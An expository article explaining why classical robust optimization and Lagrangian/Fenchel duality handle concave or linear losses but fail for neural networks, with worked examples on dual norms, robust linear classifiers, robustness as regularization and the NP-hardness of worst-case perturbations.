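# Why classical robust optimization fails on neural networks: non-convex, non-concave losses and the limits of duality

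## The worst-case perturbation problem

Robust optimization is the branch of mathematical optimization that judges decisions by their worst-case outcomes. A modeller specifies the set of errors that might affect the data, called the uncertainty set, without assigning probabilities to them, and then searches for the decision whose worst outcome over that set is best.

Small errors in the data can make an optimal solution violate its constraints badly. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski take a linear program with 1,000 variables from a public test library and let the imprecise coefficients of one constraint vary by 0.1 percent. In the worst case, the solution that was optimal for the original coefficients violates that constraint by about 450 percent of its right-hand side. A robust solution that guards against errors of this size worsened the objective by less than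 1 percent on every problem in the library.

A. L. Soyster introduced robust linear programming in this form in 1973, but little followed until about 1997, when Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, and independently Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret, revived the subject within convex optimization. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) traces the worst-case formulation back further, to the statistician Abraham Wald. The paper applies it to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ almost invisibly from ordinary ones but make a neural network err.

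Classical robust optimization owes much of its success to duality, which replaces a maximization with a minimization. Whether the replacement is exact depends on the shape of the function being maximized. The theory covers convex and concave functions, but a neural network's loss, as a function of its input, is neither.

### The min-max problem

Take N data points, each an input vector xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and a classifier with parameters θ. A loss function L measures how badly the classifier does on a single point. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss. Robust training first lets a perturbation δ from a permitted set U alter each input, and counts the largest loss that any such δ can cause:

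minimize over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : δ ∈ U }

The worst-case perturbation problem consists of a maximization nested inside a minimization. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful perturbation of one data point while θ is fixed. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts θ. Mądry and colleagues point out that both are hard in theory for a neural network, since the outer problem is non-convex and the inner one is non-concave (both terms are defined below).

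Non-concavity in the perturbation is a more serious problem than non-convexity in θ. Ordinary training is also non-convex in θ, and practitioners accept this because a good θ is useful even if it is not optimal, and its performance can be measured. But a robustness claim is about the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations, and finding a harmful perturbation does not show that no worse one exists.

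### Lower bounds, upper bounds and certificates

The loss at any single perturbation δ′ in U is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is the maximum over all of U. If the network misclassifies xᵢ + δ′, it is not robust at xᵢ. If it classifies xᵢ + δ′ correctly, that shows almost nothing about its robustness, because U contains infinitely many other perturbations. A better search can raise the lower bound, but Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most harmful example.

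A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in U changes the predicted class, and it needs a provable upper bound on the worst case. A tractable problem whose value is never below the true worst case is a safe approximation, but the bound it gives may be loose. If every attack tried fails but the bound is too high to rule out a successful one, it remains undecided whether the point is robust.

The same asymmetry affects training. Lowering an upper bound guarantees that the true worst-case loss stays at or below it, but lowering a lower bound can leave the loss high at a perturbation that the search missed.

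### Norm balls and dual norms

A norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of a perturbation, and U is usually a norm ball, the set of all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some radius ε. Three norms are common: the maximum norm (the largest absolute entry), the Euclidean norm, and the sum norm (the sum of absolute values). For δ = (0.3, −0.4), they equal 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. With images, a ball in the maximum norm lets every pixel change by up to ε at once, while a ball in the sum norm limits the total change across all pixels to ε, which may be concentrated in a few of them.

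Each norm has a dual norm, whose value at a vector c is the largest inner product c·δ possible when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. For example, let c = (3, −4). Under the maximum norm, the best choice is δ = (1, −1), which gives 7, the sum of the absolute values of c's entries. Under the sum norm, the best choice is δ = (0, −1), which puts the whole perturbation on the entry of c with the larger absolute value and gives 4, the maximum norm of c. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so it gives 5. For a ball of radius ε, these values are multiplied by ε.

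### ReLU networks and their score differences

A ReLU network alternates two operations. The first is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix W and adds a vector b. The second, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, applies max(0, ·) to each entry: positive entries pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. So

z₁ = W₁x + b₁,  z₂ = W₂ · max(0, z₁) + b₂,

and so on up to the last layer, whose output holds one score for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

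The loss is a function of these scores, and it helps to remove it from the problem. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) does so under two assumptions. The loss must be shift-invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged. It must also be monotone, meaning that the loss does not fall if no wrong class's score falls relative to the true class's score. The usual classification losses, including the multiclass hinge loss and cross-entropy, satisfy both assumptions, but squared error does not.

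For a wrong class k, let dₖ(δ) be the score difference, the network's score for k minus its score for the true class, both at the input x + δ. A positive value means misclassification. In these terms cross-entropy is

log(1 + Σₖ exp(dₖ(δ))),

with the sum over the wrong classes. Now let mₖ be the largest value of dₖ(δ) over U, found for each class separately. For any single δ, every dₖ(δ) is at most mₖ, so by monotonicity the loss at δ is at most the loss computed from the numbers mₖ. This holds for all δ in U, hence also for the worst one:

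max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ ∈ U } ≤ log(1 + Σₖ exp(mₖ)).

This is the first lemma of Bertsimas and colleagues, written out for cross-entropy. With two classes, the inequality becomes an equality because there is only one difference to maximize. With more classes, it can be strict because the perturbation that maximizes the difference for one wrong class may not maximize it for another.

A made-up example with three classes shows the size of the effect. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the two differences be d₂(δ) = −2 + δ and d₃(δ) = −2 − δ. The maximum of each is −1, at δ = 1 for d₂ and δ = −1 for d₃. The bound uses both maxima and gives log(1 + 2·exp(−1)) ≈ 0.551, but no single δ attains both. The true worst-case loss is about 0.349, at δ = 1, where the differences are −1 and −3.

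Maximizing over δ separately for each class does, however, give an exact test for certifying the prediction. The network keeps the true class on top for every δ in U exactly when dₖ(δ) < 0 for every wrong class and every δ in U, which is the same as mₖ < 0 for every wrong class. The maxima need not occur at the same δ, because a perturbation that succeeds against any one class breaks the certificate. In the example both maxima are −1, so the prediction is safe even though the bound on the loss is far from tight. A negative upper bound on each mₖ is also enough to certify the prediction.

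In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) certify predictions this way, with one bounding problem for each wrong class. Their sign convention is reversed, so positive values are safe. When an input's true label is unknown, they use the predicted class instead. The test then flags every input that a perturbation within the radius could have moved into its current class, but it also raises some false alarms. A certified prediction is stable within the radius but may still be wrong.

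### Convex and concave functions

The remaining problem is to maximize a score difference over a ball, and its difficulty depends on the shape of the function. A function f is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. In symbols, f(ta + (1−t)b) ≤ t·f(a) + (1−t)·f(b) for all points a and b and all t between 0 and 1. A function is concave if the segment never passes above the graph, as with a dome, and the inequality is then reversed. Affine functions are both convex and concave. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, as every norm ball does.

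Maximization is easier when the loss is concave, like a dome, because any local maximum is also the global maximum. A convex loss, shaped like a bowl, reaches its maximum on the boundary of the set of allowed perturbations, where there may be many local maxima of different heights.

### The Lagrangian dual

Write the inner problem as maximizing f(δ) subject to r(δ) ≥ 0. For the Euclidean ball, r(δ) = ε² − ‖δ‖² does the job. Lagrangian duality replaces the hard limit with a penalty. Pick a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian f(δ) + λ·r(δ). Inside the ball the added term is zero or positive, and outside it is zero or negative. Let q(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all δ whatsoever, with no constraint. Then for every δ in the ball

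f(δ) ≤ f(δ) + λ·r(δ) ≤ q(λ),

so q(λ) is an upper bound on the worst case, whichever λ ≥ 0 one picks. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound smallest.

Weak duality means that the dual value is never below the true maximum. Boyd and Vandenberghe stress in *Convex Optimization* that this holds for both convex and non-convex problems (they state it for minimization, where the dual gives lower bounds). The duality gap is the difference between the two values, and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

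Grasmair (2024), in *Lagrangian Duality*, works through one example of each outcome. The first, restated for maximization, is a linear function c·δ on the Euclidean ball of radius 1. With c = (3, −4), the dual function is q(λ) = λ + 25/(4λ) for λ > 0. It gives a bound of 7.25 at λ = 1 and 6.25 at λ = 5. The best multiplier, λ = 2.5, gives a bound of 5, which equals the true maximum.

The second example is to maximize 1/(1 + x²) subject to x² ≥ 1. The maximum is ½, at x = 1 or x = −1. For any λ > 0, the term λ(x² − 1) grows without limit as |x| increases, so only λ = 0 gives a finite bound. Setting λ = 0 drops the constraint and gives a bound of 1, which leaves a gap of ½.

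Strong duality holds when f is concave, the constraint describes a convex set through a concave r, and some point satisfies the constraint strictly (Slater's condition). A Euclidean ball of positive radius always satisfies Slater's condition because δ = 0 lies strictly inside it. Other norm balls also have a suitable r, such as ε − ‖δ‖. The perturbation set therefore meets the requirements in the standard setting, and whether strong duality holds depends on f.

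By weak duality, any λ yields a valid bound q(λ), but a certificate requires computing q(λ), which is itself a maximum over δ. If f is badly shaped, that maximum may be as hard to find as the original one, and evaluating the Lagrangian at a particular δ gives only a lower bound on q(λ). Much therefore depends on how the problem is written before taking the dual. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that equivalent formulations can have very different duals, and that introducing extra variables with equality constraints can turn a useless dual into a useful one. In a network, the intermediate values z₁, z₂ and so on can serve as these extra variables.

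### When can the inner maximum be eliminated?

Duality matters so much to robust optimization because the outer problem is already a minimization. If the inner problem has no duality gap, we can replace it with its dual, a minimization over λ, so that "minimize over θ the maximum over δ" becomes "minimize over θ and λ together". Here, a robust counterpart means an equivalent problem like this one, which no longer contains a maximum over U. Ben-Tal and colleagues use the name more broadly, for the worst-case problem itself. The question is for which losses and sets U there is a counterpart that a computer can solve, and how much we give up when there isn't one.

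As of 2021, Bertsimas and colleagues knew of no general framework for robust optimization when the loss is neither concave nor convex in the perturbation, as with neural networks. They explain that duality gives exact counterparts for concave losses, while for convex losses an exact counterpart is generally out of reach and safe approximations are used instead. Even for losses with a suitable shape, they note, the classical reformulations are hard to use in network training. These reformulations tend to add variables and constraints for every data point, whereas networks are trained by gradient descent on an unconstrained problem, often with very many high-dimensional images.

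## Losses linear or concave in the perturbation

If the loss is linear or concave in the perturbation, duality eliminates the inner maximum and leaves no gap. The linear case follows from the definition of the dual norm, and the concave case builds on the linear one.

### Linear functions and support functions

Take an affine function c·δ + b on a norm ball of radius ε. If ‖c‖∗ denotes the dual norm of c, then

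max { c·δ + b : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = b + ε·‖c‖∗.

The earlier example with c = (3, −4) gave the worst perturbations for the maximum and sum norms. Under the Euclidean norm, the worst perturbation has length ε and points in the same direction as c.

For a general uncertainty set U, the support function σ(v) = max { v·δ : δ ∈ U } takes the place of the dual norm, and the maximum of c·δ + b is b + σ(c). Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2015), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, work out support functions for many sets, including these:

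| Set U | Support function σ(v) |
|---|---|
| Maximum-norm ball of radius ε | ε times the sum norm of v |
| Euclidean ball of radius ε | ε times the Euclidean norm of v |
| Sum-norm ball of radius ε | ε times the maximum norm of v |
| Polyhedron { δ : Bδ ≤ b } | min { b·z : Bᵀz = v, z ≥ 0 } |
| Intersection of U₁ and U₂ | min { σ₁(v₁) + σ₂(v₂) : v₁ + v₂ = v } |
| All sums of a point in U₁ and a point in U₂ | σ₁(v) + σ₂(v) |

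The rule for intersections requires closed convex sets whose relative interiors overlap (the relative interior of a set is its interior within the smallest flat space that contains it). For example, let U contain the perturbations that change each entry by at most 1 and all entries by at most 1.5 in total, and let c = (3, −4). The largest value of c·δ is 7 under the first limit alone and 6 under the second alone. Under both limits it is 5.5, reached at δ = (0.5, −1). The rule gives the same number by splitting c into (3, −3), maximized over the sum-norm ball, and (0, −1), maximized over the maximum-norm ball, which gives 1.5·3 + 1·1 = 5.5.

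In robust linear programming, suppose the coefficients of a constraint a·x ≤ β may differ from their nominal values a⁰ by any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The constraint holds for every such δ exactly when a⁰·x + ε‖x‖∗ ≤ β, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that with ellipsoidal uncertainty, the extra term is a Euclidean norm and the linear program becomes a conic quadratic program. In *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, Nemirovski (2012) states that an uncertain linear program has a tractable robust counterpart whenever its uncertainty set is tractable, but he calls tractability a "rare commodity" for uncertain conic quadratic problems. Their constraints contain a norm of the uncertain data, and a norm is convex, so finding the worst case means maximizing a convex function.

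### The Fenchel robust counterpart

Now let f be any concave function of δ. The dual comes from the device that Boyd and Vandenberghe recommend, an extra variable tied down by an equality. Make a copy u of the perturbation, and maximize f(δ) subject to δ = u and u ∈ U. The equality gets a vector of multipliers v, with one entry per coordinate and no restriction on sign. The Lagrangian is f(δ) + v·(u − δ), and because δ and u are now free of each other, its largest value splits into two separate maxima:

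max { v·u : u ∈ U } + max { f(δ) − v·δ : all δ }.

The first is the support function σ(v). The second is −f∗(v), where

f∗(v) = min { v·δ − f(δ) : all δ }

is the concave conjugate of f. Weak duality then gives f(δ) ≤ σ(v) − f∗(v) for every δ in U and every v.

Among all affine functions with slope v, the lowest one that is at or above f everywhere is v·δ − f∗(v). The dual therefore bounds f from above by an affine function and applies the linear formula to that function. If no affine function with slope v stays above f, then f∗(v) = −∞ and that v gives no useful bound. Similarly, the convex conjugate of a function h is the largest value of v·δ − h(δ) over all δ, and it determines the highest affine function with slope v that is at or below h everywhere.

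For a concave f, the best of these bounds is exact:

max { f(δ) : δ ∈ U } = min over v of { σ(v) − f∗(v) }.

To see why, let m be the maximum of f on U. Because f is concave, the points on or below its graph form a convex set. The points over U at a height above m form a second convex set that does not overlap the first, so a hyperplane separates the two. If the hyperplane is not vertical, it is the graph of an affine function that is at least f everywhere and at most m on U. Applying the linear formula to this function gives a bound of at most m, and by weak duality no bound can be smaller than m.

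This is an application of Fenchel's duality theorem, and Ben-Tal and colleagues turn it into a general recipe for robust constraints. They write the uncertain data as a⁰ + Aζ, where ζ ranges over a set Z. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The constraint function is concave in the uncertain data for every value of the decision variables.
- Z is non-empty, convex and compact, with 0 in its relative interior.
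- The nominal value a⁰ lies in the relative interior of the region where the function is defined, again for every value of the decision variables. This rules out the vertical hyperplane.

The last two conditions always hold for a norm ball around zero and a function that is finite for every δ, so only concavity needs checking. Without concavity, σ(v) − f∗(v) is still an upper bound for every v, so the counterpart remains a safe approximation.

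For example, let f(δ) = δ − δ² on the interval from −¼ to ¼. The function rises until δ = ½, so its maximum on the interval is at the right end, where f(¼) = ¼ − 1/16 = 0.1875.

For the dual, the support function of the interval is σ(v) = |v|/4. The conjugate is the smallest value of vδ − δ + δ², which occurs at δ = (1 − v)/2 and equals −(1 − v)²/4. The bound is therefore

σ(v) − f∗(v) = |v|/4 + (1 − v)²/4.

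The bound is 0.25 at v = 0, where it equals the unconstrained maximum of f, and 0.25 again at v = 1. Its minimum is at v = ½, where it equals 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875, the same as the primal value. The best v is the slope of f at the worst perturbation, so the optimal affine function is the tangent there, ½δ + 1/16.

### Two separate computations and one minimization

In the formula σ(v) − f∗(v), the first term depends only on the uncertainty set and the second only on the function, so a modeller who changes either the norm or the loss has to recompute only one term. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2013) use this separation in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, where they build uncertainty sets from statistical tests. They describe each set's support function once, which makes the robust constraint tractable for affine functions and many other concave ones.

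Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, design an uncertainty set for data that must stay positive, such as prices or power demand. A large ellipsoid around positive values also contains negative ones, which can leave the robust problem with no feasible solution. Their set contains only positive values. They derive its dual form and test it on energy planning and support vector machines.

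The other advantage of the formula is that its minimum merges with the outer minimization. If the function also depends on parameters θ, then

min over θ of max over δ ∈ U of f(θ, δ) = min over θ and v of { σ(v) − f∗(θ, v) }.

Constraining the worst case to be at most zero requires the minimum of σ(v) − f∗(θ, v) over v to be at most zero. Any v with σ(v) − f∗(θ, v) ≤ 0 proves that θ is robust, so a solver can drop the minimum and treat v as one more unknown, without finding the best v. A maximum over δ cannot be dropped this way, because the inequality would have to be checked for every δ.

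In training, the joint problem needs a separate v for each data point, with as many entries as the input. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, that adds about 47 million variables. The joint problem may also be hard to solve, because the theorem assumes nothing about how f depends on θ. If f is convex in θ as well as concave in δ, the counterpart is jointly convex in θ and v. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that most of the counterparts they derive can then be solved in polynomial time by interior-point methods.

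For an affine function c·δ + b, the extra variable disappears. Any affine function that stays above c·δ + b everywhere must have slope c, so f∗(v) = −∞ unless v = c, and the formula gives b + σ(c).

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x, and the label y is +1 or −1. Its margin at a data point is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The margin is the negative of the score difference. Since it is linear in the perturbation, its smallest value over a norm ball is

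y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗.

Let w = (1, −2), x = (1, 0) and y = +1, with a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1. The margin without a perturbation is 1. The dual norm of w is 1 + 2 = 3, so the worst-case margin is 1 − 0.1·3 = 0.7. The perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) attains this margin, since it changes the input to (0.9, 0.1) and 0.9 − 2·0.1 = 0.7. A positive worst-case margin certifies the prediction, and the margin is positive for every radius below 1/3. With the same radius, the worst-case margin is about 0.78 under the Euclidean norm and 0.8 under the sum norm.

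Under the maximum norm, the margin a linear classifier can lose grows with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and weights that average 0.05 in absolute value, changing every input by 0.1 can lower the margin by 3.92. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) point out that linear models provided a counterexample to the idea that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nonlinear.

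The logistic loss of a linear classifier, log(1 + exp(−margin)), is a convex function of an affine function of δ. It is therefore convex in δ, not concave, and the theorem above does not cover it. The Fenchel bound is infinite for any nonzero w because the loss flattens out on one side of the decision boundary and keeps rising on the other, so no affine function stays above it on both sides.

The worst case is nevertheless easy to compute, because the loss depends on δ only through the margin and falls as the margin rises. The perturbation that minimizes the margin must also maximize the loss:

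max { log(1 + exp(−y w·(x + δ))) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖∗)).

In the example, the loss rises from log(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.313 to log(1 + exp(−0.7)) ≈ 0.403.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a more general version in which the loss need not be monotone. As δ ranges over the ball, w·(x + δ) takes every value between w·x − ε‖w‖∗ and w·x + ε‖w‖∗. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at one of the two ends, so it is enough to compare two numbers, whatever the dimension of the input. For squared error in regression, where y is now a real number, this gives

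max { (y − w·(x + δ))² : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)².

Both arguments apply only when the loss depends on a single linear function of δ. With three or more classes, cross-entropy depends on several such functions, so comparing two endpoints no longer gives its maximum. But the difference between any two class scores of a linear classifier is affine in δ, so the dual-norm formula still gives an exact certificate.

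### Training a robust linear model

The robust logistic loss is also convex in w, because the exponent −y w·x + ε‖w‖∗ is convex in w and the loss increases with it. Robust training of a linear classifier is therefore a convex problem with no inner maximum. A general-purpose convex solver can solve it but is slow when there are many variables.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) develop faster solvers for this purpose in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. The term ε‖w‖∗ is the same for every data point, so they replace it with a single new variable constrained to be at least ε‖w‖∗. This makes the objective smooth and leaves the non-smooth norm only in the constraint. After k steps of projected gradient descent, the distance from the optimal value is at most proportional to 1/k, or 1/k² with acceleration. The usual deep-learning approach, which computes an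 attack and then takes a gradient step on the attacked data, guarantees only a 1/√k rate here, even though the attack is exact for a linear model.

For regression, they use a series of ridge regressions instead. On a dataset of 504 wheat lines with whole-genome data, their solver converged in under five minutes, while the general-purpose solver CVXPY had not converged after a day. The robust model explained 35 percent of the variance in the target trait, compared with 38 percent for the Lasso, a standard method described below. The interquartile ranges overlap almost entirely (27 to 46 percent and 27 to 41 percent), so neither method is clearly more accurate. The robust model used a default radius, whereas the Lasso needed cross-validation to set its penalty.

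### Robustness as regularization

The term ε‖w‖∗ resembles a regularization penalty, which modellers add to a training loss to keep the weights small and limit overfitting. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared Euclidean norm of w to the mean squared error, and the Lasso adds a multiple of the sum norm of w, which sets many weights to exactly zero. In the robust losses above, however, the norm is inside the loss. Whether it can be moved outside depends largely on whether the data points have separate perturbation budgets or share one.

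El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, treat a shared budget. Let X be the matrix of inputs and y the vector of targets, both uncertain, and let ρ limit the Euclidean norm of all the errors in X and y taken together. The worst-case residual is then

‖Xw − y‖ + ρ·√(‖w‖² + 1),

with Euclidean norms throughout. The worst error pushes the residual further in the direction it already has, so the two lengths add. El Ghaoui and Lebret minimize the worst-case residual at a cost similar to that of one singular value decomposition of X. They interpret the result as Tikhonov regularization, of which ridge regression is the simplest case, with the advantage that the error bound determines the size of the penalty. If the errors must follow a known pattern, such as equal entries along each diagonal of X, the worst error above may not be allowed.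 The authors give a separate polynomial-time method for that case.

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), summed over the data, plus a penalty on w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that this training problem is equivalent to a robust problem without a penalty, in which the perturbations of all N data points satisfy ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_N‖ ≤ c. The worst-case total hinge loss is the unperturbed total plus c‖w‖∗.

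The proof first shows that moving a point by δᵢ lowers its margin by at most ‖δᵢ‖·‖w‖∗ and raises its hinge loss by no more than that, so the total increase in loss is at most c‖w‖∗. It then shows that an attacker can reach this limit by using the whole budget c on one misclassified point, where the hinge loss is already positive and rises by exactly as much as the margin falls.

The second part requires every choice of weights to misclassify at least one point, so the equivalence holds only for data that no linear classifier can separate. On separable data, the penalty can exceed the true increase in loss. For example, if every margin is at least 3 and c‖w‖∗ = 1, no allowed perturbation causes hinge loss, but the regularized objective still equals 1.

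This equivalence does not apply to adversarial training, which gives each point its own radius. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as too conservative for random noise, because they allow every point to suffer its worst error at once. In their comparison, if N points share a total budget of c, the smallest set with separate budgets that contains the shared-budget set allows a total perturbation of N·c. But separate budgets are the natural model of an attacker who can alter each input the classifier receives, and the total over a training set means little in that case.

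With separate budgets, the robust squared error for regression is the mean of (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε‖w‖∗)². Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a multiple of ‖w‖∗², and a cross term in which the norm multiplies the size of the residual. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) determine when minimizing this is the same as using a familiar method:

- *Lasso and ridge regression.* The match is exact if the targets are non-negative, the inputs have mean zero, and the solution satisfies ‖w‖∗ ≤ |yᵢ|/‖xᵢ‖ for every data point. No residual is then negative, so the average absolute residual equals the average target and does not depend on w. What remains is the squared error plus an increasing function of ‖w‖∗. Perturbations in the maximum norm correspond to the Lasso and those in the Euclidean norm to ridge regression, but there is no closed formula that converts ε into the usual penalty weight.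 If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, a similar match holds approximately without the other conditions.
- *The minimum-norm interpolator.* When there are more parameters than data points, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. If the data matrix has full row rank, the one with the smallest dual norm solves the robust problem exactly when ε is positive and no larger than a threshold that one can compute from the data.
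- *The square-root Lasso.* This method penalizes the square root of the mean squared error instead of the mean squared error itself. It is equivalent to a robust problem with a separate budget for each input feature, which all the data points share.

The threshold in the second result makes robust regression behave differently from ridge regression. For a single data point with target 1, an input x of Euclidean length 1, and w = a·x, the robust error before squaring is |1 − a| + ε|a|. The minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1, and at a = 0 for any ε above 1. Ridge regression with penalty weight λ gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows and fits perfectly only in the limit as λ goes to zero. So increasing the radius ε changes neither the robust solution nor its robustness as long as ε stays below the threshold.

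In the usual error bound for the Lasso, the penalty weight must grow in proportion to the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues find that in their bound for maximum-norm perturbations, the required radius depends on a ratio in which the noise level cancels out. This is why a default radius could compete with cross-validation on the wheat data. When the attacker perturbs the data distribution instead of individual points, duality again leads to norm penalties for some linear models.

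### Linear models of nonlinear features

The dual-norm formula also applies to some classifiers that are nonlinear in the input. A kernel method maps x to a feature vector Φ(x), often of infinite dimension, and applies a linear model to the features. If the attacker could perturb the features directly by any vector of norm at most r, the worst-case change in the score would be r‖w‖, where ‖·‖ is the norm of the feature space.

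An attacker who perturbs the input can reach only some of these feature vectors, but if every allowed input perturbation moves the features by at most r, the maximum loss in feature space is an upper bound on the maximum loss over allowed inputs. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), an input perturbation of Euclidean length s moves the features by √(2 − 2·exp(−s²/2)). At s = 0.1 this is just under 0.1, so r = 0.1 gives a valid bound.

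Xu and colleagues used this relation to show that robustness in the feature space implies robustness in the input space. Their equivalence with the regularized support vector machine only partly carries over to kernels, because some kernels, including the Gaussian, always make the data separable, and the penalty is then only an upper bound. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) bases a training method on feature perturbations, solves the inner maximization exactly, and gives conditions under which the result bounds the loss under input perturbations.

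In these methods the feature map is fixed and only the linear part is trained, so r does not change during training. A neural network learns its features, and how far an input perturbation can move them depends on the weights of the earlier layers. One can linearize the network around x and apply the dual-norm formula to the approximation, but the result is a guarantee only if it also accounts for the linearization error.

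## Losses convex in the perturbation

When the loss is convex in the perturbation, the inner problem is to maximize a convex function. Den Hertog (2018), in *Is DRO the Only Approach for Optimization Problems with Convex Uncertainty?*, calls robust constraints "easy" when they are concave in the uncertain data and "hard" when they are convex in it. (DRO is distributionally robust optimization, where the uncertainty concerns a probability distribution.) Finding the worst case is NP-hard even for some very simple ReLU networks that are convex in their input.

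### Maxima at the vertices

On the interval from −1 to 1, the convex function f(δ) = δ² + δ has its minimum at δ = −½, and a downhill search reaches it from any starting point. An uphill search that starts to the right of −½ ends at δ = 1, where f = 2, but one that starts to the left ends at δ = −1, where f = 0. Both ends are local maxima, and the slope at one end does not determine the value of f at the other.

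In higher dimensions, the corners of the uncertainty set play the role of the two ends. Every point δ of a polytope (a bounded set with flat faces) is a weighted average Σ tⱼvⱼ of its vertices vⱼ, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If f is convex, then

f(δ) ≤ Σ tⱼ·f(vⱼ) ≤ maxⱼ f(vⱼ),

so at least one vertex attains the maximum. Evaluating f at every vertex therefore gives the exact worst case, at a cost that depends on the norm. The maximum-norm ball in d dimensions is a box with 2^d vertices. The sum-norm ball has only 2d, because each of its vertices spends the whole radius on one entry, with either sign. For images of 784 pixels, that means about 10^236 vertices for the box and 1,568 for the sum-norm ball. The Euclidean ball has no finite list of candidates, since any point on its surface could be the worst one.

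Some convex functions are easy to maximize even on a box. Ben-Tal and colleagues treat functions of the form f₁(δ₁) + … + f_d(δ_d), in which each entry has its own term. The worst end for one entry does not depend on the others, so 2d evaluations are enough. A single maximum of affine functions is also easy, because the order of two maximizations does not matter:

max { maxⱼ (cⱼ·δ + bⱼ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = maxⱼ (bⱼ + ε‖cⱼ‖∗).

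Sums of such maxima are harder, because the terms share entries of δ and may need different values of them.

### Maximum cut as a ReLU network

A cut of a graph divides its vertices into two groups, and the size of the cut is the number of edges between them. Finding the largest cut is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Give each vertex i of the graph a number δᵢ between −1 and 1, and let

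h(δ) = Σ |δᵢ − δⱼ|/2,

with one term for each edge between vertices i and j. Every term is convex, so h is convex and reaches its maximum at a vertex of the box, where every δᵢ is 1 or −1. These signs divide the graph's vertices into two groups. An edge contributes 1 to h if its ends have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign, so the largest value of h on the box is the size of the maximum cut.

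Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), the function h is also a ReLU network with one hidden layer. It has two hidden neurons for each edge, and every output weight is ½. Any ReLU network with one hidden layer and non-negative output weights is convex in its input, because it is a sum of convex functions.

Certification is just as hard. Suppose a classifier's score difference is h(δ) − k + ½ for some whole number k. Some perturbation in the box makes it positive exactly when the graph has a cut of at least k edges. If there is no such cut, the score difference is at most −½ throughout the box and the prediction is safe. An efficient way to test whether such predictions are safe would therefore also solve maximum cut efficiently. Later work gives finer complexity results for networks.

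Minimizing h is much easier because it can be written as a linear program. Each edge gets a variable y that is at least (δᵢ − δⱼ)/2 and at least (δⱼ − δᵢ)/2, and the program minimizes the sum of these variables. The same method works for any sum of maxima of affine functions. For a network of this kind, finding the perturbation that most harms the true class is NP-hard, even though finding the one that most helps it is easy.

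### Bounds for each term separately

The triangle is the smallest graph on which the simple bounds fail. Two of its three vertices must be in the same group, so a cut contains at most two edges, and the maximum of h is 2. Each of the three terms can reach 1 on its own, so their separate maxima sum to 3.

Gorissen and den Hertog (2015), in *Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions*, found this termwise bound in many applied papers, most of which did not mention that it is conservative. The bound arises when a modeller first rewrites the problem with one variable y per term, as in the linear program above, and then requires the constraints to hold for every perturbation. The rewriting is exact without uncertainty, but with uncertainty each y must be a single number at least as large as its term's worst case, even if different terms have their worst cases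 at different perturbations.

The variables y are only a modelling device, so they may depend on δ. If each could be any function of δ, the bound would be exact. An affine decision rule is a compromise that sets y = v + w·δ and lets the optimizer choose v and w. For a term maxⱼ (cⱼ·δ + bⱼ) on a norm ball, the rule stays above the term exactly when v ≥ bⱼ + ε‖cⱼ − w‖∗ for every j. The bound on the whole sum is then

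Σ v + ε‖Σ w‖∗,

with both sums over the terms, and the best choice of v and w is a convex problem. Setting every w to zero gives the termwise bound again.

Affine rules can remove the gap. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the sum max(0, δ) + max(0, −δ) equals |δ|, which has a maximum of 1. The termwise bound is 2, but the rules ½ + ½δ and ½ − ½δ bound the two terms from above and add up to 1.

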